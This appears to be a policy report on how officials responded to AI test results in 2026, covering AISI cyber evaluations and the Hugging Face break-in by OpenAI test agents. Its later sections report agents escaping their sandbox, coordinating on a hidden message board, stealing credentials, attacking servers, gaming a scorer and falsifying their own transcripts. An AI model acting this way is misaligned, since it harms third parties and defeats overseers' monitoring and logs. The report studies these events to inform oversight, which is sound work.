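On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the institute had left a weak route for models to find in earlier simulations but planted none in this one, called Zero Energy. The times and costs below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

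| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The five hours in the headline was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, about a third of its median time. Its perfect score over twelve runs also doesn't prove that it would always succeed, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would get the same score about one time in twenty. But even 78% would be alarming, so the small number of runs matters less than the conditions of the test.

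Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes those conditions. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. But the models had no login credentials and no internet access.

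AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models can probably do more than they did in this test. That seems a fair description of their skill, but less so of the danger to a real company, since a model that had to get in from outside and avoid a security team might do worse.

The result also has to be compared with a threshold. OpenAI rates both GPT-6.2 models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of its Preparedness Framework. One criterion is that, given only a general goal, a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish. AISI said its findings supported the rating. Whether a simulated network with no defenders on duty counts as a hardened target is partly a matter of judgement.

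*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, reports success rates on real software and hardware of 63% on "Easy" challenges, 30% on "Medium", 39% on "Hard" and zero on "Elite". An official who read only this evaluation might conclude that the model had clear limits, but might doubt that after reading only AISI's. The labels are also a poor guide to difficulty, as the older GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the Hard challenges (17%) than on the Easy ones (14%).

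### When a model recognises the test

A model may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for humans and 50% for guessing. Models have become far more capable since then.

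In a test of ability, this problem affects failures more than successes. GPT-6.2 Astra couldn't have broken into the network by pretending, but a model that failed might have been holding back. There is no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol held back, though Thesis9 notes that it might have succeeded with more time or different prompting.

Either outcome of a test of how a model chooses to behave is open to doubt. On 28 September the AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. An official can't tell from the rate alone whether the model was less careful because it suspected that nothing was real, or whether it behaves worse when it thinks nobody is watching.

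### What a minister could do with the result

A minister who wants to know whether the public is in danger needs the success rate with safeguards on, which AISI's test didn't measure. OpenAI publishes a related figure from its own tests, in which GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help that were disguised to get past its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a big improvement, but someone who tried ten different disguises would still have a 59% chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent. They probably wouldn't be, and OpenAI monitors accounts and might block the user after the third attempt. Advisers could therefore use the same figure to reassure a minister or to frighten one.

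The minister could restrict the model, demand better safeguards or tell companies to defend themselves. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, chose the last option on the day AISI published. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) addresses organisations in general and advises them to expose less to the internet and install security updates within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

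This was sensible, and the NCSC is a cyber defence agency, not a regulator of AI companies. But OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra two weeks earlier. AISI had tested a version of it from 10 to 13 November, so the government's testers had probably seen alarming results before the launch, yet the public response was still only level one.

### The response to Claude Mythos Preview

The fastest reaction to test results came in April 2026. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser. This information did not have to be leaked, because Anthropic (2026) described a "striking leap" in test scores in its own system card. The company gave the model only to selected companies so that they could repair their software.

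That same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of several of America's largest banks to warn them. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that many of the executives were already in Washington for another event, which must have made it easier to meet at short notice. The Bank of Canada held a similar meeting three days later.

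It is unclear how far officials influenced the restricted release. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, listed "Anthropic agreeing to hold back the public release" among the steps "we" were taking. But Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* describes the decision as Anthropic's, based on its internal tests. Anthropic had talked to officials before the announcement, so both accounts could be partly right.

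The AI Security Institute (AISI) then ran its own tests of the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises. No model could complete any of these exercises before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours. AISI couldn't say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems, because the simulations had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

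On 15 April, British ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) wrote to business leaders in *AI cyber threats* that AISI had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model it had assessed. They left out the 3-in-10 figure and the absence of defenders. They also wrote that capabilities were doubling every four months instead of every eight, without explaining what was doubling. Sustained for a year, the four-month rate would mean an eightfold increase and the eight-month rate not quite a threefold one, so a reader would need to know the unit.

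These omissions did little harm because the ministers asked companies to improve basic security, and AISI had shown that the model could attack networks that lacked it. The same summary would have been a poor basis for deciding whether to ban the model. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, went a little further than advice, though it too held the potential victims to account. Natalie Black wrote to operators of essential services, linked to AISI's evaluation and told them that Ofcom would be in touch to check on their progress.

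Some American politicians used the result to support a position they probably held already. A letter to Bessent dated 3 June, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), cited Mythos while attacking the Treasury for cutting the number of bank examiners.

### Why Mythos and not another model

Several experts thought the alarm was overdone. The Record cites the security technologist Bruce Schneier, who pointed out that earlier AI tools had drawn similar warnings. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence and noted the common objection that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good on a range of hacking tests and that its launch had caused no catastrophe.

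Later testing by the AI Security Institute gives the objection some support. GPT-5.5 also completed the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10, but with so few attempts, that difference could easily be due to chance. The newer version also completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

If the scores were similar, they can't fully explain why Mythos caused such alarm. Mythos came first, which surely added to the alarm. Anthropic also gave up revenue by refusing to sell the model to the public, a signal that a finance minister could understand without knowing anything about hacking tests. So some of the alarm was probably a response to what the company did about its results rather than to the results themselves.

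Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that by November software makers were fixing hundreds of weaknesses at a time, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks. This could mean that the warnings were exaggerated or that the early repairs worked. Officials who act on a test result before anyone is hurt will often face this uncertainty, and their critics can always say they overreacted.

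### American testing and the halts to release

The American government had promised a hands-off approach to AI, but Mythos seems to have changed that. About three weeks after the announcement, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give the model to 70 organisations beyond the first 50. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that the White House cited national security and also doubted whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve everyone, including the government.

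On 5 May the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar agreements in 2024. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* states that CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers often supply versions with fewer safeguards. The agreements don't clearly match any of the five levels of response. They give officials evidence that would otherwise require a formal inquiry, but they are voluntary, so a company can presumably withdraw.

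The later halts to the release of Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, which reached level five, are the best evidence that evaluations can prompt strong government action, since nobody had been hurt and no whistleblower was involved. It helped that officials already understood the kind of attack that posed the danger and had a legal power they could use immediately.

The officials probably didn't need anything to be public. The announcement of CAISI's agreements gives the number of evaluations but none of the findings, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. CAISI has published some work, such as a comparison of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with other models, but outsiders can't check most of what it learns. A state attorney general or a member of Congress might therefore know much less about a model than the Commerce Department does.

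In May officials were also considering an executive order that would require government approval before release. President Trump signed an executive order on AI in June 2026. Whatever its effect on the government's own openness, the order did not stop companies from publishing alarming results. OpenAI announced the Critical rating for GPT-6.2 in a system card on 17 November, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) published its full technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), two weeks later.

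### The Astra model that OpenAI withheld

In late September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release a new Astra model. It said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" (quoted in Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*).

This was a company decision, not an official response, but it shows that a test result can stop a release without a government order. OpenAI had described a "blocking alignment evaluation" for GPT-6 Astra, a behavioural test the model must pass before even staff can use it. The company may have applied a similar check here.

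Outside pressure may have contributed too. The decision came three weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation, about two months after the Hugging Face break-in, and at almost the same time as AISI's finding about unsanctioned attacks by GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. An official could reasonably have asked OpenAI how the withheld model's results compared with those of the model it was still selling. If the results were similar, withholding only one model would be hard to explain. The phrase "didn't quite meet the bar" includes neither the score nor the threshold.

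### Results that governments held back

Governments sometimes suppress test results. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days trying to break AI systems at a conference in Arlington, Virginia. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the company Humane Intelligence ran the exercise. The researchers found 139 new ways to get round the systems' safeguards. For example, Meta's Llama would give information about joining terrorist groups if someone asked in Russian or Gujarati.

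NIST never published the report. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, drawing on WIRED's reporting, cites people familiar with the matter who said officials wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. One participant suspected hostility to anything connected with diversity policy. A former NIST employee said publishing such work had been "very difficult" under President Biden as well, so the change of government may not fully explain the decision.

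A leak of the full report would probably have added little about the danger. Company representatives attended the exercise and could have started repairs immediately, and the figure of 139 is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts failed. Researchers and companies had also already published many similar findings. But the report criticized NIST's own testing guidelines, parts of which participants found too vague to use, and that criticism would have been useful to other testers. A leak that included the emails about why NIST withheld the report would have been more valuable still, but as evidence about the government rather than about AI.

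Leaks of company evaluations could reveal much that published results leave out. A system card might give a model's final score but omit that staff thought the test was too easy, or that an earlier version did worse. The public also knows little about results for models that companies never release. Yet the cases of 2026 suggest that officials responded to alarming capabilities when companies disclosed them. A leak would matter most if a company had published a reassuring result while its staff knew of a worse one. The leak would then be evidence of what the company knew, which officials could use under the state laws against misleading statements.

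### Whether to wait for evidence

The International AI Safety Report, written by a panel of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, described an "evidence dilemma" in its January 2025 edition for officials who want more evidence before regulating AI. Governments that act early may impose useless or unnecessary rules, but if they wait, a sudden jump in what models can do may leave them unprepared. AISI saw such a jump with Zero Energy, a test it spent five months building. Models solved it the first time AISI used it.

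*Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani et al., 2025) argues that evidence should guide policy and that governments should also use policy to produce evidence. It recommends that governments encourage testing before release, make companies disclose more about their safety practices, protect outside researchers who look for flaws, and monitor harm after release. A government could adopt these measures without first deciding how likely a catastrophe is.

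In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) are more suspicious of the phrase "evidence-based". They point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for decades by calling for more research. They also argue that the available evidence on AI is biased, because companies control access to their models and choose what to publish, and because researchers find it easier to study harms that are already happening than ones without precedent. A government that demands a high standard of proof will therefore systematically neglect some risks, even if its officials are honest.

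The two papers' positions are closer than their titles suggest. Casper and his co-authors list fifteen goals for regulation that would help people identify and study risks, and several resemble proposals by Bommasani and colleagues. Both groups' main disagreement is with officials who treat the lack of proof as a reason to require nothing, including the records that could provide it.

Waiting for evidence is fairly easy to defend in the case of hacking, because testers can measure the ability before criminals have used it widely, and companies can repair their software in the meantime. It is much harder to defend for loss of control. A model that was willing and able to deceive its developers might pass the tests meant to detect this, and the clearest proof would be an event that nobody could reverse. Asking for equally good evidence in both cases would in practice mean acting on hacking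 and ignoring loss of control. It is also possible to ask for too little evidence, since the argument that it can't arrive in time could justify almost any restriction.

### Deciding in advance what a result will trigger

One way around the dilemma is to agree on the response before anyone knows the result. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, describes promises that if a model can do a specified dangerous thing, the developer won't release it without specified protections. People who disagree about whether AI will reach that point can still agree on what should happen if it does. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below them.

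OpenAI's record shows how much such a promise leaves open. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, if a model reached Critical, OpenAI would have to halt further development until it had specified good enough safeguards. In November 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity and released it, with tighter limits on hacking help for ordinary users and extra vetting for security professionals who wanted more. This may well be consistent with the promise, because OpenAI could have specified the safeguards by then. But OpenAI both wrote the threshold and judged whether its safeguards were sufficient. AISI's test independently supported the rating, but it was run with the safeguards switched off, so it couldn't show whether they were good enough.

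A law could give that judgement to someone else. The approval system in Senator Schiff's proposed MONITOR Act would require officials to make a decision based on the results rather than just express concern about them. Companies would then have a stronger reason to dispute the tests, or to avoid looking for abilities that might delay a product, unless the government ran the tests itself.

Legislators would also struggle to write a particular test into a statute. Constantin quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying of Zero Energy, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." A bill that made Zero Energy the standard in the summer of 2026 would have been out of date before most legislatures could vote on it. The law would need to name the danger and the consequence, and let an agency keep replacing the test.

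## The incident records of the 2026 Hugging Face break-in

The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, began as a routine hacking evaluation at OpenAI. Officials opened inquiries within weeks, and California sued the company in November 2026. Most of the records came from OpenAI itself or from outsiders who reconstructed events, so the case is a better test of documentary evidence in general than of leaks.

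### How the agents got in

OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, in which a model has to exploit a known weakness in a piece of software and bring back a hidden string of text, called a flag, as proof. It ran the models as agents, which take many steps on their own, and switched off some safeguards to measure their full capabilities. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access, but they all installed software through the same program, Artifactory.

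According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents stuck on them started looking for ways to cheat. The agents noticed traces of one another in Artifactory and began using it as a message board. They then exploited flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet, where they found login credentials belonging to Hugging Face users.

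Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The Record reported that Hugging Face later counted 17,600 hostile actions over five days. The known damage was modest. Nobody was hurt, and Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with its public models. The incident was alarming mainly because no person had told the agents to attack anyone.

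### The first notices

Hugging Face was the first to tell the public, announcing on 16 July in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had broken in. It didn't say whose system it was. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intruder had affected its own data. On 20 July, while looking into an alert on its own network, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on another company's service. It realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same attack.

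OpenAI (2026) published its first notice on 21 July. It called the break-in "an unprecedented cyber incident" and explained that the models had been trying to cheat on a test. The notice didn't mention the message board, the number of agents or any earlier warning signs. An update a week later added that the agents had used four accounts on other services. The first notice had called the more capable of the two models "pre-release", but the update described it as a research prototype that OpenAI had never meant to release.

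Officials could learn from these notices that OpenAI had failed to contain its models, but not whether anyone at the company had foreseen the failure. Several officials acted without that information.

On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced their AI Kill Switch Act and named the incident as an example. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that the draft is dated 13 July, before anyone had disclosed the break-in. The bill would require companies to report certain dangerous events only when they happen outside "structured testing", so OpenAI might not have had to report this one.

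On 4 August, fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records. Their letter (Office of the Iowa Attorney General, 2026) cited a Reuters story in which unnamed sources said that OpenAI hadn't noticed the hacking for a week. The attorneys general also demanded that OpenAI not punish whistleblowers, according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*. They evidently expected that insiders might have more to tell. A Republican and a Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee jointly asked for a briefing, according to an announcement by the committee's Democrats. Some Senate Democrats cited the incident to the Trump administration as a reason for more federal oversight, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models*.

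The most detailed early request came from Representative Greg Casar and 28 other House Democrats. In a letter of 10 August, published by Representative Casar's office (2026), they put 23 questions to OpenAI and asked it to release the incident logs publicly. They took their facts from both companies' notices, test results that OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute had disclosed, and press reports, and didn't cite anyone's estimate of extinction risk. Most of the questions concerned what had happened, such as when the agents reached the internet and which models took part. In the sixth, they asked whether anyone inside or outside OpenAI had warned the company of such an incident.

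On 24 August, the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI, the first compulsory step. This level two response came two days before OpenAI published its full report and two weeks before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic.

### What OpenAI's technical report added

OpenAI had begun to disclose an earlier history at a security conference in early August. As Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported, researchers from the company said that agents had broken into its own testing infrastructure weeks before the attack. The technical report of 26 August added what staff had seen at the time:

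- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and some agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents that were using Artifactory to exchange messages and move through the network, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.
- On 5 July, after another alert, staff found that the agents had gained administrator-level control of Artifactory. They took the program offline and fixed some of its weaknesses.
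- On 7 July, OpenAI restarted its hacking tests. By the next day, agents had set up a new message board and were on the internet again.

These dates changed what critics could accuse OpenAI of. In July, the attack seemed to have surprised the company because nobody there had noticed it. By the end of August, OpenAI's own account showed that some employees had noticed the agents' behaviour three times before the break-in. The company conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

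The report contains many more warning signs than these, but some may not have been noticed at the time. For example, an agent tried to reach the internet through Artifactory on 8 May, and another left its first note there on 12 May. OpenAI gives exact dates for these events, but its report doesn't describe anyone noticing them that day. A log entry that nobody reads until months later can show that monitoring was poor, but it isn't evidence that anyone knew about the event when it happened.

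Staff noticed some of the events, but that doesn't prove that OpenAI's leaders understood the danger. According to the report, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents didn't know about the message board in early July. If that is true, the people who restarted the tests didn't know what colleagues had known for up to six weeks. A court might not treat knowledge held by only some employees as the company's knowledge. But OpenAI benefits from this explanation and is also its source, so an investigator would want to see the messages between the two groups.

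According to *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026), OpenAI also admitted in the report that its training had sometimes rewarded models for using unintended methods, which may have taught them to look for weaknesses in their surroundings. This makes it harder to treat the break-in as a freak event.

These admissions are more credible because OpenAI wrote the report, and a company has no obvious reason to invent facts that help its critics. They are also easier to use in court because they come from OpenAI. The account could still be incomplete, since OpenAI had the most to lose from disclosing damaging facts.

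### METR's investigation and the missing logs

METR published its findings on the same day. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. They also corrected OpenAI's first explanation, given in July, that the models broke in to get the test's solutions. The agents seem to have broken in mainly to learn how the scoring worked. They had already found a way to work out the flags but didn't submit them because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a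 check, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

The investigators found that agents had researched how to falsify their own transcripts, which was the most worrying finding for anyone who relies on logs. In about 7% of the transcripts evaluated, an agent had disguised some of its actions by making a different command appear in the record. All of this falsification was small in scale, but investigators might not detect falsification by a more capable model.

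Wijk and colleagues describe the limits of their investigation at length. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. They could not cover the warning signs in May or the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. There was too much material to read, so they relied heavily on AI tools, which often made mistakes. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published version, though the investigators wrote that it had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions. They also acknowledged that a fear of discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators had affected some of their drafting decisions, which gives officials a reason to want a second investigation on terms that the company doesn't set.

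OpenAI answered Casar's questions on 31 August, a week late and without the logs. In his reply two days later, Casar (2026) wrote that the company had pointed him to its conference talk, its blog post, METR's findings and technical reports from other companies. He called the answer insufficient and objected that "six days of supervised access is not public release".

Casar wrote in his second letter that OpenAI's own systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July and that "in each case, evaluations were allowed to continue". The technical report fully supports this for June, but his statement is less accurate for July, when OpenAI shut down the compromised program and restarted the tests after two days of repairs. Casar still wanted to know, among other things, how many times OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission and whether the company had informed law enforcement.

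Asking OpenAI to publish the agents' logs was probably a mistake. The logs could help attackers, so OpenAI can more easily defend refusing to publish them than refusing to show them to Congress in confidence. They would also mostly show what the agents did, so an official would need the managers' emails and chat messages to establish what the managers knew.

### What outsiders found on the web

The agents had used public websites to store files and talk to one another, so they left evidence that OpenAI couldn't withhold. In early September, outside researchers found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German wiki, where agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had communicated for weeks. OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters reported it, according to Nolan (2026). Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about it for weeks. Researchers soon said they had found at least ten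 more sites.

On 17 September, Reuters reported that the agents had begun probing Hugging Face itself as early as 13 May, nearly two months before the break-in. Claims Journal carried the story as *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026). In it, the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller describes evidence that agents took over two user accounts and sent oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers. Two outside experts agreed that the agents were OpenAI's.

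OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the event of 13 May. Its technical report mentions that an agent used a stolen credential that day to look for a biology file, but a reader would not have guessed from this that agents had also apparently tested Hugging Face's defences. The discovery is weaker evidence against OpenAI than it first appears, because neither the researchers nor OpenAI found that the probing led to a breach or formed part of the July attack. Nothing in the story shows that OpenAI's staff noticed the probing in May, and Wiedermann-Moeller's complaint was that they had missed it.

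OpenAI's uneven openness fits Grossman's account of disclosure, in which silence hurts a company only when the audience knows that it has something to disclose. Hugging Face had its own records of the July attack, so OpenAI couldn't have kept quiet about it for long. OpenAI said nothing about the wiki posts until September, when people outside the company seem to have first connected them to it. Some of the other gaps arose because OpenAI didn't know what its agents had done. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI's employees learned of their agents' activity on RubyGems, a software library, only when an outside group found it.

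Senator Richard Blumenthal drew much of the material for his letter of 9 September from the wiki posts (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026). He asked when OpenAI had learned of the posts and why it hadn't disclosed them, citing the researchers' suggestion that it had known by June. He also relied on METR's report, on press coverage of the limits OpenAI had placed on METR, and on OpenAI's admission that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was "less monitorable". His letter doesn't mention Coxon, who had resigned the day before, or any estimate of the risk of extinction.

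Blumenthal did use expert judgement on one point, citing safety researchers who thought technical changes in Astra could make a similar investigation harder in future. Their warning was specific enough to lead to a question OpenAI could answer, about how it had tested the effect of those changes on its records.

### Hawley's inquiry

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to OpenAI at almost the same time. Deccan Chronicle dates his letter to 9 September, and CyberScoop's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* dates it to 8 September. The later date is more likely, since the letter mentions the extinction estimate that Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, gave in reply to Coxon's post. Hawley opened a formal inquiry, asked the company 16 questions and demanded internal communications and policies by 1 October.

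In his letter, he was most alarmed that the company apparently "knew that the AI agents were exhibiting rogue behavior" but carried on testing, as quoted in International Business Times' *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing* (2026). He based this accusation on the dates in OpenAI's report, citing the message boards that OpenAI had known about by May, the agents' administrator access on 26 June, and the decision in early July to restart the tests "without understanding what the agents were doing".

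These are two separate accusations. OpenAI's staff saw agents misbehaving on 27 June and let the test run on, so it is fair to say they knew about the misbehaviour. Leaders who restart a test without understanding what went wrong are careless, or perhaps reckless, but they don't necessarily know that the misbehaviour will resume. Hawley's own word for OpenAI's conduct was "reckless", which the records support better than the claim that the company knowingly let an attack happen.

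Hawley took all of these facts from records, but he also cited the warnings. According to Axios, he wrote that three Anthropic researchers had that week put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. CyberScoop attributes the estimate only to Hubinger. The inquiry would cover the "growing allegations of the existential risk of new AI products" as well as the break-in. The estimate made the inquiry seem more urgent, but Hawley didn't need it to show wrongdoing by OpenAI.

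The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* notes that the evidence for Hawley's main charge came from OpenAI itself. It also warns that a letter with a deadline isn't a subpoena, and that companies often respond to congressional letters with documents that don't answer the questions. Hawley's earlier inquiry into Meta's chatbot rules gives reason to take that warning seriously. But with his involvement, senators from both parties were now pressing OpenAI, and his questions about who had approved the restart were harder to evade because the company had already published the date.

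### The staff emails and California's lawsuit

On 29 September, the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the break-in because they worried that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of the story.

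These emails are the clearest leak among the main records. They also show how expressed concern can become documentary evidence. The employees wrote them as warnings, but after the break-in they were evidence that executives had received a warning about monitoring and had given a reason for not acting on it. They fill a gap in the technical report, in which the people who noticed trouble were mostly security staff and an unnamed internal team.

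How much the employees' concerns prove depends on how they were worded. A worry that monitoring is inadequate is more specific than a fear that AI is dangerous, but less specific than a warning that agents could escape through Artifactory. The statement that nothing changed afterwards rests on the employees' word. Marcus, a longstanding critic of the industry, predicts that the story will be "Exhibit One" in any lawsuit and compares it to the Ford Pinto scandal. The best-known Pinto memo meant something different in context, and a court would need the complete exchange here too, including anything the executives did later.

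On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI to make it change its business practices, according to the Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports his central claim that a lack of safeguards led to the break-in. The state considers the break-in a foreseeable result of that lack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

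It is easier to prove that OpenAI should have foreseen an attack than that it knew one was coming, which would require evidence of what particular people believed. To prove foreseeability, the state could point to the alerts of June and July, even if nobody at the company understood them. The staff emails could support either argument. They became public seven weeks before the suit, but a state can take longer than that to prepare a complaint against a large company, so the emails may have strengthened a case already under way.

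California's AI safety law, SB 53, may not have required OpenAI to report the break-in, because an escape that does no serious harm is reportable only if, among other things, the model deceived its developer. METR's finding about falsified transcripts is the closest evidence of such deception. But the agents were mainly trying to fool an automated scorer, and a court would have to decide whether that counts as deceiving the developer. The public might never learn whether OpenAI reported the incident under the law, since such reports are confidential.

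### OpenAI's pause and the response in Washington

OpenAI stopped some of its work without an order from any official. On 25 July it halted all training and use of the research prototype and of models derived from it. Three days later its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the attack had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). Casar asked in his first letter whether Altman meant every model or only the prototype. The Next Web later reported that OpenAI had paused *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, on its most capable models until it had improved security.

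The pause also delayed GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September, eight days after publishing its technical report. The release doesn't show when all of the training resumed, because a company can release a finished model while still holding back work on others. OpenAI wrote in the report that it would allow models to be used again case by case, with restricted network access and closer monitoring.

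This was more drastic than anything officials ordered after the break-in, and OpenAI itself chose what to stop and under what conditions to restart. Officials may have had some informal influence, since Casar's letter cites a report that Altman was about to show the White House his most powerful model for approval. Blumenthal was unhappy with the result and asked why, only weeks after OpenAI's agents had evaded its safeguards, the company had released a model that it admitted was harder to monitor.

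On the day of Blumenthal's letter, OpenAI also urged Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules, including a duty to give written notice when a model gets around security controls. Such a duty could have alerted officials to the events of May and June before the attack. OpenAI would lose relatively little from a rule that makes its competitors publish their failures, since it has already had to publish its own, but that doesn't make the proposal a bad one.

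The US government did not adopt binding rules on AI that autumn. On 29 September, the White House reached a voluntary accord on AI, and opponents reportedly blocked a bill for mandatory reviews. The New York Times published its story about the emails the same day, probably too late to affect either outcome. Congress had still not passed a law on frontier AI by early December.

### Harm, records or warnings

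Officials might have responded as they did because of the break-in itself, the records of it, or the resignation warnings of early September. The order of events helps distinguish these explanations.

| Date in 2026 | What came out | How it came out | What officials did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–21 July | Notices from Hugging Face and OpenAI | Published by the companies | Bill citing the incident, 23 July; demand to preserve records, 4 August; Casar's questions, 10 August; Alabama's subpoena, 24 August |
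| 26 August | OpenAI's technical report and METR's investigation | Published by OpenAI; reconstructed by outsiders with OpenAI's permission | Casar's second letter, 2 September |
| Early September | Posts on the German wiki | Reconstructed by outsiders | Blumenthal's letter, 9 September |
| 8–9 September | Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's estimate | Public statements | Hawley's inquiry, about 9 September |
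| 17 September | Evidence of probing in May | Reconstructed by outsiders | No separate response known |
| 29 September | Staff emails | Leaked | California's lawsuit, 16 November |

The break-in and the first notices were enough to prompt a level two response. Alabama issued its subpoena before the resignations and before anyone outside OpenAI knew about the 27 June alert. The damage was small by the standards of most corporate scandals, so officials were probably reacting to what the agents had shown they could do. It also helped that the victim, Hugging Face, was an outside company with its own evidence and reasons to publish it. There is no such victim when a company discovers a problem only in its own laboratory.

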